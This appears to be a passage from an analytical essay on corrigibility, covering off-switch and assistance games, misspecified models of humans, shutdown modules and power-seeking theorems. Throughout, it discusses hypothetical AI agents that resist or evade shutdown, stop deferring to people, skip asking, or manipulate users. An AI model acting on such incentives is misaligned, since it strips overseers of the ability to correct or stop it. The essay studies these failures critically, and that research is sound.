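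In the first round the robot proposes *a* and the human says "off". If this were the only round, the robot would comply, because it has learned that *a* is worth no more than 0. But with 99 rounds left, shutting down would mean giving up whatever *b* may be worth, so the robot skips the rest of the round, stays on and proposes *b* in the next one.

The problem is that the human has only two replies, so "off" has to mean both "don't do *a*" and "stop altogether". Freedman and Gleave add a third reply, "wait", which the human uses when she wants the robot to do *b*. If she says "off", the robot can conclude that nothing it might do later is worth staying on for, so it has no reason to disobey.

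This repair requires a human who never says "off" by mistake and who already knows the value of everything the robot might propose later. Suppose the robot hears "off" but thinks there is a 1% chance that she misspoke and that *b* is worth 1 per round. If her next answer will be reliable, staying on to ask about *b* is worth about 0.99, which is 1% of the 99 it could still gain. Asking doesn't reduce the reward and she can still refuse, so the robot loses nothing by staying on. Any chance of a mistake, however small, would have the same effect, so the repaired guarantee holds only if that chance is exactly zero.

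If asking a question carried a penalty of 1, this robot would shut down. In a game of 10,000 rounds, the penalty would have to be about 100 to have the same effect. A machine that expects to keep working for longer can gain more by second-guessing an order to stop.

Newer models include repetition from the start. In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), an AI moves through many states. In each, it chooses whether to act or ask, and the human chooses whether to trust or oversee it. The original off-switch game is the special case in which there is only one decision and the human always oversees, and can only permit the action or shut the machine down. The AI's incentive to ask comes from the rewards it learns, whereas the original robot's came from uncertainty about what the human wants. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends the partially observable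 game to many rounds and requires any agents the machine creates to be correctable too.

### The price of a question

Freedman and Gleave point out that a plan covering many rounds is hard for a person to judge. They suggest that she could approve only plans in which the robot proposes each small step before taking it. But then the number of questions grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and every question takes up her time.

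For a single decision, a faultless answer is worth the smaller of G and L, the robot's expected gain and expected loss from acting. Suppose being asked a question lowers Alice's utility by 1. If Rob's prior for the hotel runs from −40 to 60, the answer is worth 8, so he asks. If it runs from −10 to 90, the answer is worth only 0.5, so he books the hotel without asking.

Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who value the off switch shouldn't penalise a robot for communicating. But answering questions takes people's time. If a designer leaves that time out of the robot's objective, the robot may behave like the household robot that Freedman and Gleave imagine, which asks before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a couch cushion. A robot that takes people's time into account will skip many of these questions. Freedman and Gleave leave open whether such a robot is corrigible,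 since it sometimes acts without giving anyone a chance to stop it but still shuts down when told to.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) combines private information with a penalty for asking questions. A warehouse robot is about to grasp an item on a high shelf. The grasp is worth 430 to the operator if the rack is sound, but the robot's sensors show that a bracket is giving way, which makes the grasp worth −840. The operator can't see the bracket and puts the chance of such a hazard at 30%. She therefore estimates the grasp's value at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so if she treats a question from the robot as routine, she will approve. The robot can predict this. Since asking carries a penalty of 100 and would change nothing, it goes ahead without asking.

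If the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the operator will stop it as soon as it asks. The robot is unsure whether she minds a toppled stack, but asking is then worthwhile if it thinks the chance that she does is above about 12% (100/840).

This failure arises partly because Tong's robot can only act or ask, whereas the robot of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could also switch itself off. In Tong's example, the robot assigns equal probability to the operator being a type who would lose 840 and a type who wouldn't mind. If it could switch itself off, it would proceed only if the second type gained more than 840 from a grasp that will probably bring down the stack.

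Repetition can help in Tong's model. After a load falls, the operator becomes more suspicious and starts to use her veto. The robot can also accept a lower payoff now by asking a question that she ignores, so that she will take the next one seriously. Extra rounds strengthen deference in this model because the human learns about the robot, whereas they weaken it in Freedman and Gleave's game because the robot can use them to learn more about what the human wants.

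### Two machines with one supervisor

In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) ask whether machines that defer when alone also defer when working alongside other machines. In their example, two machines each control an advertising campaign, and a manager who sometimes makes mistakes can stop either one. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the payoff is 40% of what the first would have earned alone plus 60% of what the second would have earned alone. Each machine expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48.

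If the other campaign is off, each machine slightly prefers asking, which is worth 0.49, to launching, which is worth 0.48. When both are active, the only stable outcome is that both launch without asking. A machine that asks gives the manager the chance to run only the other campaign, and the machine expects that campaign to lose money. By their own estimates, the machines get −0.10 and 0.10 when both launch, compared with 0.39 and 0.40 if both had asked.

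Deference carries over from one machine to two if the payoffs simply add up. Agrawal and colleagues call this case "knife-edge" because even a constant bonus for running both campaigns can end deference. In their setting, a machine defers as long as it expects its action to add no more than 0.5. A machine that expects 0.4 from its own campaign therefore stops deferring if the bonus exceeds 0.1.

This failure depends on the manager making mistakes. If she made none and knew all the payoffs, she would always pick the best option left open to her, so a machine could never do worse by asking her, whatever the other machine did. Private information undermines deference even when the human is perfectly rational, but in this model a second machine undermines it only when the manager is not perfectly rational.

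### How mild are the failures?

Freedman and Gleave find some reassurance in how their robots fail. The robots typically pause or wait for more information, and are unlikely to carry out the plan the human has just rejected. Freedman and Gleave suggest that corrigibility "may fail gracefully" and that researchers should treat it as a matter of degree. They call for research on whether the resulting harm can be bounded.

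Some of the examples fit this description. The robot in the 100-round game ignores the order to shut down, but it doesn't do *a*. The file-deletion assistant asks about the code that might crash the computer, but not when the worst result is a failed deletion. It does this because the user's answers can be right for only one type of code, and the optimal pair uses them for the type where her veto is worth more.

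These models don't limit how large the harm can be. If every payoff in the File Deletion Game were a million times larger, the same policies would be optimal, and the assistant would risk a loss of a million without asking. The 100-round robot is harmless only if the human objected to the action it proposed. If she wanted it off because she had noticed a fault in the robot itself, then by staying on to look for other work it does what she was trying to prevent. Tong's robot even carries out a grasp that it knows is likely to topple the stack.

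Garber and colleagues argue that the payoff function may leave out some of what the human cares about. She may then have reason to complain about an optimal policy pair even though it earns her the highest possible payoff, because a machine that avoids shutdown to increase the payoff may be acting against her wishes.

One commenter on Freedman and Gleave's post doubted that people can safely judge small steps, because a person could approve every bit that an AI sends over an internet connection without understanding what the whole message will do. The commenter also argued that a CIRL agent isn't close to being corrigible, because it lets people correct its beliefs about its objective but doesn't provide for correction at every deeper level. Freedman replied that some of the behaviour in the post, such as doing nothing until the robot learns more, might be close to corrigible, but that optimal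 CIRL agents may not often behave that way. The post's examples support this narrower claim better than they support any general claim about graceful failure.

Gleave said he wouldn't want a strictly corrigible assistant that asks for approval before every minor action. He would prefer one that asks only when it is uncertain, provided its uncertainty is well calibrated. The commenter who had objected to small steps also thought the post put too much weight on human rationality. On this view, a robot can cope with a human's mistakes if it knows exactly what kind she makes, and serious problems arise when its model of her is wrong.

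## What if the machine's model of us is wrong?

The off-switch theorem and its error thresholds rank the robot's options by the robot's own estimates. They assume that the robot has a sound prior over what the human wants and a correct model of how her wants affect her behaviour. If either is wrong, the robot can reason exactly as the theorem describes and still ignore an order it ought to obey.

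### A plus sign in place of a minus sign

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) gives the robot a programming error. The human's reward depends on a number θ (theta), which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Only she knows θ. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. She tells the robot which to take, and it treats her order as evidence about θ.

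Nine times in ten, the robot has the right formula. One time in ten, a sign error turns the formula into 2 + 52θ, and the robot treats it as correct. The faulty formula values the risky action at 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the robot takes the action whatever she says, and learning that θ is 1 only makes the action look better.

In 5% of games, the robot is faulty and θ is 1. The loss in each of these games is 50, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. Even if the human always gives the right order, the average payoff is −1.05, so she would do better without the robot.

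Carey then lets the human order a shutdown, worth 0, after the robot has chosen the risky action but before any harm occurs. This doesn't help, because although her order still carries information about θ, the faulty robot expects at least 2 from carrying on, whatever the value of θ. The table shows what happens under this design and three others when the robot is faulty and θ is 1.

| Design | What the faulty robot does | Outcome |
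| --- | --- | --- |
| Treats a shutdown order as evidence | Carries on | −50 |
| Obeys a shutdown order automatically | Shuts down | 0 |
| Obeys automatically, but can avoid the place where the order would reach it | Takes the detour | −50 |
| Obeys automatically and earns a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down | 0, but a working robot also shuts down and does nothing useful |

With automatic obedience, the human can order the safe action first and a shutdown second. A working robot takes the safe action and earns 1, while a faulty one starts the risky action and then stops, so the average payoff is 0.9. The detour cancels this benefit because the faulty robot has a reason to take it. That robot thinks the human could order a shutdown only by mistake, but it knows she sometimes makes mistakes, and the detour removes that small risk.

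Carey also tries giving the robot a reward for shutting down that exactly equals what it would have expected from carrying on. Even a slight gain or loss from avoiding the order then decides what the robot does. It accepts the order if avoiding it would bring a slight loss, but not if avoiding it would bring a slight gain, perhaps because the robot can use the button's parts for something else.

The sign error is only one character of code, but it is numerically large. A robot that had −40 or even −3 in place of −52 would still have shut down when told to. If only one robot in twenty had the sign error, the average payoff would be slightly positive, but each faulty robot would be just as disobedient. The example shows that some errors, though not all, can remove the robot's incentive to obey, that programmers could easily make such an error, and that the human's orders then can't correct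 it. Carey adds that a mistaken prior could have the same effect.

### A machine that has finished learning

Carey's robot has the wrong formula from the start, but a robot that starts out unsure can also learn a wrong answer and then stop deferring to people. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes this difficulty. A machine that is unsure of its goal has some reason to let better-informed people switch it off and take over. But it does even better by learning the goal from watching them and then pursuing it itself. Once it has learned everything it thinks it can, it has no reason to defer. If it can foresee this, it already has a reason to resist shutdown.

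*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that has three theories: people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer lunges for the off switch. The AI drops that theory and finds the other two equally likely. It expects to achieve half of the possible value if it guesses between them, so shutting down is better if it thinks people would achieve more than half by themselves. If a million theories were left instead of two, people would need to achieve only about a millionth of the possible value.

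This comparison makes deference seem easy to obtain because it leaves out the AI's option to stay on, find out which theory is right and then achieve nearly all of the value. Adding theories lowers the value of guessing, but it doesn't make shutdown better than staying on to learn.

If the AI ends up with an accurate picture of what people want, they may lose nothing when it stops deferring to them. But this is dangerous if all its theories about what they want are wrong, because evidence can only help it choose among those theories. In a comment on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Gleave imagines an AI that is convinced you love vanilla ice cream. If you beg for chocolate, it may conclude that you have a bias against admitting your plain tastes.

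*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* also reports an exchange between Russell, whose centre at Berkeley works on assistance games, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Russell objected to the charge that a rule for learning values merely moves the problem up a level. He argued that writing a square-root algorithm is real progress over guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct learning rule is almost certainly much simpler than a full description of human values. But he replied that if the rule is wrong, the machine will pursue whatever it has learned and won't let people stop it.

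Russell also held that the machine would let people switch it off, for the reasons in the original off-switch paper. Those reasons apply only while the machine has doubts that a human decision could settle. The main question is therefore whether designers can get the learning rule right before they have to rely on it, which they must do even if the machine is uncertain about values.

### Features the robot doesn't know about

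Milli and colleagues study a more ordinary error, in which the robot's model lacks a feature that the human cares about. Their robot treats what the human wants as a weighted sum of features and learns the weights from her orders. It disobeys any order that no set of weights could justify. Suppose Rob knows that Alice likes comfort and dislikes expense, but its model has no feature for noise. She orders a quiet hotel that is more expensive and less comfortable than another. Rob can't explain this choice, so it treats the order as a mistake and books the other hotel.

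In simulations with ten possible actions, robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the right model, but in the long run they gained just as much from acting independently. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

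A wrong estimate of how erratic the human is can do less damage. If the robot picks the weights that best explain the human's orders, a wrong estimate multiplies every weight by the same factor and leaves the best action unchanged. The theoretically optimal robot lacks this protection because it combines the orders with a prior, so its choices depend on its estimate of how reliable those orders are.

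Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys for an initial period (ten orders in the simulations) and checks, for each order, whether it would have chosen the same action if it had seen only that order. A robot with the right features nearly always would, so if the check often fails, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot outperformed one without the test when features were missing and did equally well when none were.

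Carey describes an error that the test misses. Suppose a robot registers a good action and a bad one as the same action, and always performs the bad one. The human keeps ordering the good action, and to the robot, its predictions of her look perfect. It passes the test and then repeats the bad action indefinitely, so if the good action was shutting down, the robot will never shut down.

### Four conditions for stopping when it should

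In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) call an agent *shutdown aligned* if it shuts down whenever, given what the human has observed, continuing would be worse for her. They prove that an assistance-game agent is shutdown aligned if four conditions hold.

| Condition | What can go wrong without it |
| --- | --- |
| The agent has learned the human's values | It averages over several possible sets of values and carries on, although this particular human would be better off if it stopped |
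| The agent's decision to shut down takes effect | It decides to stop, but other agents that it has created keep working |
| The human never requests shutdown when carrying on would be better | A request no longer proves that shutdown is better, so the agent may dismiss a justified one as a mistake |
| The agent knows what the human has observed | She has seen signs of harm that it hasn't, so it can't work out that she has reason to want it off |

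The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so an agent that fails one of them loses the guarantee but may still behave well. The condition about values is the most awkward because it requires the machine to already know what people want, while deference was attractive because it let people correct a machine that did not yet know.

An agent can be shutdown aligned without being obedient. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what she asks. It still counts as shutdown aligned because it works out what she really wants and stops whenever stopping is better for her. But if she wanted it to do as she said, she would be better off without a chatbot.

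They also show how a wrong model of the human can turn a gain into a loss. A person has one of three preferences, all equally likely. The agent believes that manipulating her will shift her report by one place and that it can correct for the shift. If it is right, manipulation is worth more than 2/3 on average. If manipulation leaves her report unchanged, the correction turns every right answer into a wrong one, and the average is −2/3, which is worse than the 0 from shutting down. An agent that leaves her alone and does as she says gets 2/3 under either model. An agent that takes both models seriously will therefore leave her alone if manipulation brings only a small gain.

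### How far can a small error distort the inferred values?

An assistance-game robot has to infer what people want from what they do, a task called *inverse reinforcement learning*. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask how wrong the inferred reward function can be if the robot's model of human behaviour is slightly wrong. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where the orders are opposite. Around 0.5, the orders are largely unrelated.

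One such error concerns the discount factor, which multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. Suppose Alice can go straight to her hotel, which is worth 1 to her, or first stop at a café, which is worth 0. Rob watches her go straight to the hotel. Rob assumes her discount factor is 0.90, but it is 0.89.

Alice's choice fits the true rewards, but it also fits a reward function that gives 180 for reaching the café and −200 for going on to the hotel. With Rob's factor, the detour is worth 180 − 0.90 × 200 = 0, so going straight to the hotel still looks best. With Alice's real factor, the same reward function makes the detour worth 180 − 178 = 2, so the detour ranks first. If her factor were 0.899, rewards of 1,800 and −2,000 would have the same effect.

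Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises for any error in the discount factor, however small, in any environment where actions make a difference. No robot that uses a standard behavioural model can then guarantee a distance below 0.5. The same is true if the robot is slightly wrong about how likely each outcome of an action is.

A small error in the observed behaviour is even worse by this measure, since it can almost completely reverse the inferred ranking. Someone who slightly prefers one option behaves almost exactly like someone who slightly prefers the other, so a tiny error can confuse the two. But the measure ignores how strong a preference is, and a person who is nearly indifferent loses little if the robot gets her ranking backwards.

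Under the usual noisily rational model, a wrong assumption about how erratic the human is doesn't distort the ranking. This agrees with what Milli and colleagues found for the robot that picks the best-fitting weights.

All these results describe the worst case. A single pair of reward functions is enough to break the guarantee, even if the robot would almost never confuse the two. A robot that prefers simple explanations would be unlikely to decide that Alice gains 180 by reaching a café and loses 200 by leaving it. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the robot to plausible reward functions might restore some guarantees, if the true one is among them. Their theorems show that a designer can't rule out large distortions just by making the errors small, but not that small errors usually cause large distortions. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an earlier paper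 by the same researchers, notes that the standard behavioural models are wrong in most applications, so some error is nearly certain.

### Could the machine simply model our mistakes?

The commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* has a point that a robot could cope with mistakes it models exactly. If Alice always gives the wrong answer and Rob knows it, her answers are as informative as correct ones. Rob does the opposite of what she says, and she gets the hotels she likes. But Rob also carries on when she presses the off switch, so an exact model of her mistakes protects her interests without giving her any control over the machine.

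It is also unclear where an exact model would come from. An Alice who loves expensive hotels and chooses well behaves like an Alice who hates them and always chooses badly. Skalse and Abate cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that a robot can't learn both her values and her way of choosing from her behaviour alone, even if it favours the simplest combination of the two. The robot needs some further assumption about people, which may be wrong.

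Freedman replied to the commenter that removing all error from a model of humans seems impossible without fully simulating their minds. Freedman preferred systems that tolerate such errors, possibly by staying uncertain about which model is right. This would help in Carey and Everitt's manipulation example, where the agent could weigh two candidate models, but not in the case of Carey's faulty robot, which treated its formula as certain.

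Gleave made the fair point that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly. To his knowledge, CIRL's developers never claimed that it would keep a machine correctable under the kinds of error Carey introduced.

### One small part that has to work

People need a shutdown button most when everything else has failed. Carey argues that the button shouldn't depend on a flawless prior, reward function and classification of actions. Carey proposes a small, simple module that detects shutdown commands and overrides the rest of the system. Ideally, programmers could verify its code rigorously, which they can't do for an entire model of human values. In Carey's game, automatic obedience was enough to turn an average loss into a gain.

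But Carey also requires that the rest of the system, which nobody has verified, have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and have a small incentive to keep it. When the faulty robot took the detour, its shutdown code was correct, but the robot never went where the code could operate.

The proposal still requires less than the deference theorems do, because the machine doesn't need to know what people want as long as it doesn't work against the module. Carey thought it "quite feasible" to describe such a system within the CIRL framework, but didn't construct one. Other researchers have tried to build correctable agents without relying on uncertainty about values.

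Someone also has to specify what the module should do. Carey and Everitt point out that cutting power to a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and would achieve little if the system had already passed its work to other agents.

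## Do most goals favour power, and does the answer depend on how states are counted?

Carey's shutdown module works only if the rest of the machine has no incentive to work against it. That incentive could be common, because Turner and colleagues prove that in many environments most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. Their theorems compare what different reward functions favour. Each agent maximises an arbitrary reward function, and it neither shares a human's utility function nor is uncertain about it.

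### A robot with four places to end up

A cleaning robot at a junction can either switch itself off or enter a corridor and then stay for good in the kitchen, the hall or the study. These states and actions form a Markov decision process (MDP) without a reward function. Turner and colleagues keep the states and actions fixed and ask how the best policy changes with the rewards.

Suppose the robot doesn't discount the future and maximises its average reward over unlimited time. Rewards along the way then make no difference, so it goes to whichever of the four end states has the highest reward. If the rewards are independent draws from one continuous distribution, each end state is equally likely to be the best, so switching off is optimal for 25% of reward functions and avoiding shutdown is optimal for the other 75%.

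A robot that discounts the future has less reason to avoid shutdown. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is γ, the share of reward functions for which the robot avoids shutdown is 50% + 25% × γ. At γ = 0 the robot looks only one step ahead and compares the reward for shutdown with the reward for the corridor, so it avoids shutdown for half of the reward functions.

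Turner and colleagues define the *power* of a state as the average value that an agent could obtain from it across many reward functions:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

V\*(s) is the total discounted reward from state s onwards under the best policy, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over reward functions. R(s) is subtracted because the agent is already in s and can't influence that reward. The factor in front converts the total into an amount per step. Without it, power would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

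If rewards are drawn evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The corridor has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws. The robot therefore has more power if it enters the corridor than if it switches off. But these figures depend on the distribution of rewards. If every reward function under consideration gave 1 to shutdown and 0 to every other state, shutdown would be the most powerful state.

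### What "most" means

Turner and colleagues rearrange rewards to get a claim that doesn't depend on one distribution. Suppose shutdown is worth 8, the kitchen 5, the hall 3 and the study 1. Ignoring the junction and the corridor, there are 24 ways to assign these numbers to the four end states. Six of them put the 8 on shutdown, and the other 18 favour staying on. "Most reward functions favour staying on" means that, for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour staying on as favour shutdown.

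The proof pairs each reward function that favours shutdown with a different one that favours staying on. Relabelling shutdown as "kitchen" turns the single future available after switching off into one of the three available from the corridor. In the theorem's terms, the corridor's futures *contain a copy* of the shutdown future. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and the kitchen turns any function that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on. In the example, the swap makes the kitchen worth 8. A second swap restores the original function, so no two functions share a partner. The functions that favour shutdown therefore can't outnumber those that favour staying on. The count is 18 to 6 in favour of staying on because the hall and the study have no counterpart on the shutdown side.

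Shutdown fits this pattern because modellers often represent it as a single state that the agent can never leave. In Turner and colleagues' Pac-Man example, a player who turns left runs into a ghost and stays in a "game over" state, while a player who turns right can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour turning right, even though few of them resemble the game's usual score. The "game over" state shows the final position on the board, so a player who dies somewhere else ends up in a different state. The theorem therefore shows that most reward functions favour not dying at that moment, which is weaker than favouring survival.

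### Splitting the shutdown state

Suppose the robot's arm can come to rest in any of nine positions when it switches off, and a second modeller records each position as a separate state. Nine of the twelve end states are now shutdown states, so if their rewards are independent, 75% of reward functions favour shutdown. The theorem now supports the opposite conclusion, because the nine shutdown states contain a copy of the three rooms. Three arm positions would have produced a tie, and four are enough to reverse the result.

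But the reward may not depend on where the robot's arm rests. If all nine shutdown states must have the same reward, they count as one draw, and avoiding shutdown is again optimal for 75% of reward functions.

| End states | How the rewards vary | Share that avoids shutdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 shutdown state, 3 rooms | All independent | 75% |
| 9 shutdown states, 3 rooms | All independent | 25% |
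| 9 shutdown states, 3 rooms | One shared reward for the shutdown states | 75% |
| 9 shutdown states, 3 rooms | One shared reward for the shutdown states and another for the rooms | 50% |

The number of states changes the conclusion only if the agent values them independently. Slight differences in value have little effect. With rewards between 0 and 1, if each arm position can raise or lower a common shutdown reward by at most 0.01, at least 74% of reward functions still lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

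This assumption is easy to miss because the theorem covers every reward function, including those that ignore the arm. It enters when the rewards are rearranged among the states. Suppose each of the nine shutdown states is worth 1 and the three rooms are worth 2, 3 and 6. A robot with these rewards doesn't care about its arm and goes to the room worth 6. But in 75% of the rearrangements of these twelve numbers, the 6 falls on a shutdown state. The theorem counts all of these as favouring shutdown, although they describe robots that value one exact arm position much more than any other.

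### Does the machine's design settle the count?

A forum user called ofer raised a similar problem with the example of a student who records every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the modeller includes the blog in the state, two routes to the same place lead to different states, because the blog entries differ. The graph of states becomes a tree with the same number of branches at every fork. The possible futures from any two forks are then identical except for their labels, so every state has the same power. Including the blog therefore removes any tendency to seek power, even though the blog affects nothing.

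In *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, Alexander Turner, the theorem's lead author, writes that he no longer thinks the results depend on subjective modelling choices. Engineers decide what an agent observes and what signals it can send. A Pac-Man agent might receive the game screen and send back a move. Together with the rules of the game, these encodings determine the MDP. Turner rejects as false, and falsifiable, the claim a critic might make that running into the ghost leads to 5 googolplex different states that merely look alike to us, because the agent's encoding makes no such distinctions. (A googolplex is a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros.) He accepts that if the encoding did make them, optimal policies would tend to make Pac-Man die at once.

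One commenter agreed with Turner's conclusion but objected that the subjective choice had only moved to how states are encoded. For example, an engineer could give the Pac-Man agent three states: the start, the ghost, and living happily ever after. Turning right would then offer no more options than turning left. Turner replied that a forecaster should consider which encodings engineers might use, decide which reward functions to expect under each, and then apply the theorem. He thought it plausible that the choice of encoding would matter little in practice, but did not claim that this was the case.

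Turner's reply refutes the objection that anyone can get any verdict by describing the same machine differently. Once the cleaning robot exists, we can inspect its software to see whether nine arm positions count as nine states or one. The reply is less useful for machines that nobody has built, because a forecaster has to guess the encoding, and a wrong guess can reverse the verdict. It also doesn't settle how the machine values its states, since an encoding that records the arm's position allows a reward function to depend on that position but doesn't make such a reward function likely.

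### Machines whose state is the whole conversation

Some machines have a state that keeps a similar record, so the blog example is less contrived than it may look. ofer describes a sales chatbot whose state is all the text that it and the customer have written so far. Different conversations therefore never lead to the same state. If the text includes messages that the chatbot sends after the customer has closed the browser window, the map is a tree with equal branches, and power is the same everywhere. Turner agreed, writing "Optimal policies do not have particular tendencies in this model", and he saw no problem in that.

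For such a machine, the encoding does give a definite answer, but the answer can depend on a minor detail of the software. Suppose a chatbot chooses between two replies at each of ten turns, and one of its two possible first replies makes the customer leave. The reward depends only on the final transcript, and each transcript has an independent reward. If the record stops when the customer leaves, that reply leads to one final transcript and the other leads to 2⁹ = 512, so about 99.8% of reward functions favour keeping the customer. If the software instead lets the chatbot keep writing after the customer has left, which the customer wouldn't notice, each first reply leads to 512 final transcripts, and only half of reward functions favour keeping the customer.

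ofer didn't accept that such a chatbot would be free of dangerous incentives. If its reward were the money that customers pay, a sufficiently capable chatbot might find a message that manipulates a customer into handing it control of computers and other resources. Turner replied that this is a claim about one reward function, while instrumental convergence is a claim about most of them. He added that events in the world can neither expand nor restrict this chatbot's ability to produce text, so it has no general reason to prefer messages that bring it resources.

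Turner is right about what the theorem covers, but this gives little reassurance about the chatbot. "No particular tendency" means that harmful and harmless messages are each optimal for equally many rearrangements of the rewards. A company that rewards its chatbot for revenue has chosen one reward function, and the theorem doesn't show whether that one favours manipulation. ofer suggested weighting reward functions by how likely people are to build machines that pursue them, giving simpler ones more weight. A reward function that ignores most of the transcript is simpler than one that gives every transcript its own unrelated value. Under such a weighting, a tendency to seek power could return, just as the robot went back to avoiding shutdown when it ignored the position of its arm.

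### Dreamland

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad uses the counting argument against its usual conclusion. He starts with a map in which an agent can enter a left room, enter a right room or shut down. He then replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent can move from any state to any other in one step but can never leave. Each state in Dreamland corresponds to something harmless inside the machine, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, its futures contain a copy of each room's futures, so by the theorem most reward functions favour entering Dreamland over entering either room.

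Thorstad thinks that defenders of the power-seeking argument have two responses. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers could easily remove the danger by giving their machines a Dreamland to retire to. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would notice that all these states are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this response, but says that it abandons the kind of counting that made shutdown look unattractive. He had already published the dilemma in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), where he adds that defenders who choose the second response would need a substantive account of how agents evaluate states, and would lose most of what the theorem offers.

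Turner's point about encodings doesn't avoid this dilemma, because engineers would build Dreamland into the machine, whereas the nine arm positions were one modeller's description. Turner's remark about the 5 googolplex endings commits him to the first response, since he accepts that optimal policies would tend to choose death if the agent's encoding really offered that many versions of it.

The fact that "most reward functions" favour Dreamland doesn't imply that it would work as a safety measure. Suppose a robot cares only about how many paperclips exist, and Dreamland contains none. Dreamland's million ways to count sheep are all worth the same to the robot, and it stays out if it can make a single paperclip elsewhere. Dreamland attracts a machine only if one of Dreamland's states is worth more to the machine than anything outside, and adding states makes this likely only when the machine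 values them independently.

The second response also keeps more of the original argument than Thorstad allows. In the third row of the table, the robot treats all the shutdown states alike and still avoids them under 75% of reward functions. Defenders need to assume that the agent sees little difference between ways of being switched off and large differences between the things it could do if it stayed on. Thorstad is right that the theorem doesn't supply this premise about values. The premise is plausible for a machine with ambitions in the outside world, but less so for one that has finished its only task and is indifferent to everything that happens next, which is closer to the fourth row.

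### More power, but less often optimal

Power measures how well an agent can do, but Turner and colleagues prove that this does not make optimal policies power-seeking by definition. In one of their environments, going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4, and going north-east leads to a state with a power of 2/3. Yet going north-east is optimal with a probability of 2/3, and going north with a probability of only 1/3.

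A simple map gives the same numbers. Suppose a robot can go either to a lobby or straight to a landing that leads to two rooms. From the lobby, it can stay or walk on to the landing. The lobby has more power than the landing because the robot can end up in three places from the lobby (the lobby or either room) but only two from the landing. Yet going to the lobby is worthwhile only if the lobby is the best of the three places. Two times in three, one of the rooms is best, and the robot does better to go straight to the landing. The lobby's power counts both rooms, even though the robot can reach them sooner without going through the lobby.

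For this reason, Turner and colleagues warn that their main theorem shows where agents tend to end up, not which actions they take to get there. The two results agree when each of two options rules out every future the other allows, and the futures under one option contain a copy of those under the other. A choice about shutdown usually meets these conditions, because a machine that is off can't reach any other state. A choice about how many resources to gather before starting work may not.

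### Chance, ignorance and other limits

The theorem also requires the futures on one side to match the other side exactly after relabelling. Turner and colleagues note that irregular randomness can make this condition hard to meet, and they hope for later results about sets of futures that are "almost similar". A little randomness is enough to break the guarantee. Suppose that shutdown always works, but when the cleaning robot heads for one room, it ends up in one of the other two 1% of the time. Take a reward function that gives 1 to three of the four end states and 0 to the fourth. In three of its four rearrangements, the 0 falls on a room. The robot then prefers shutdown, which is worth 1, to heading for the best room, which is worth 0.995 on average. Most rearrangements therefore favour shutdown, and this holds for any error rate above zero.

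The theorem's claim about every reward function therefore holds only when its assumptions hold exactly. The result for a typical reward function is much less sensitive to small errors. If the rewards are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the same 1% error lowers the share of reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown only from 75% to about 74.6%.

Counting reachable states can also overstate what a real agent can do. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy would lead you to buy the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say you have the power to win. In their example, the left side of a fork offers two end states that are easy to find. The right side offers three, but reaching either of two of them requires picking one specific action from a number of actions that has ten billion zeros. The right side tends to have more power under the formal definition. However,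 an agent that explores by trial and error would almost certainly never find the two hidden states, so in practice it has more options on the left. Turner and colleagues propose a variant of power that averages over the policies an agent actually has, but their main theorems use the original definition.

The restriction to optimal policies in finite MDPs also matters, because learned policies are rarely optimal and most real tasks are only partly observable. It is a conjecture that agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power takes it from others. They also say their results don't mathematically prove that superintelligent machines will seek power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which is sympathetic to instrumental convergence, likewise notes that such theorems make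 substantial assumptions about the decisions an agent faces.

In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner extended the results to many kinds of decision-maker that aren't optimal, provided that changing a parameter, such as the reward function, can redirect them towards different outcomes. He also showed that the share of parameter settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the power at stake. In the robot's case, replacing the three rooms with 99 would raise the share of independent reward functions that avoid shutdown from 75% to 99%. Turner drew the stronger conclusion that an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction", since most possible goals conflict with ours.

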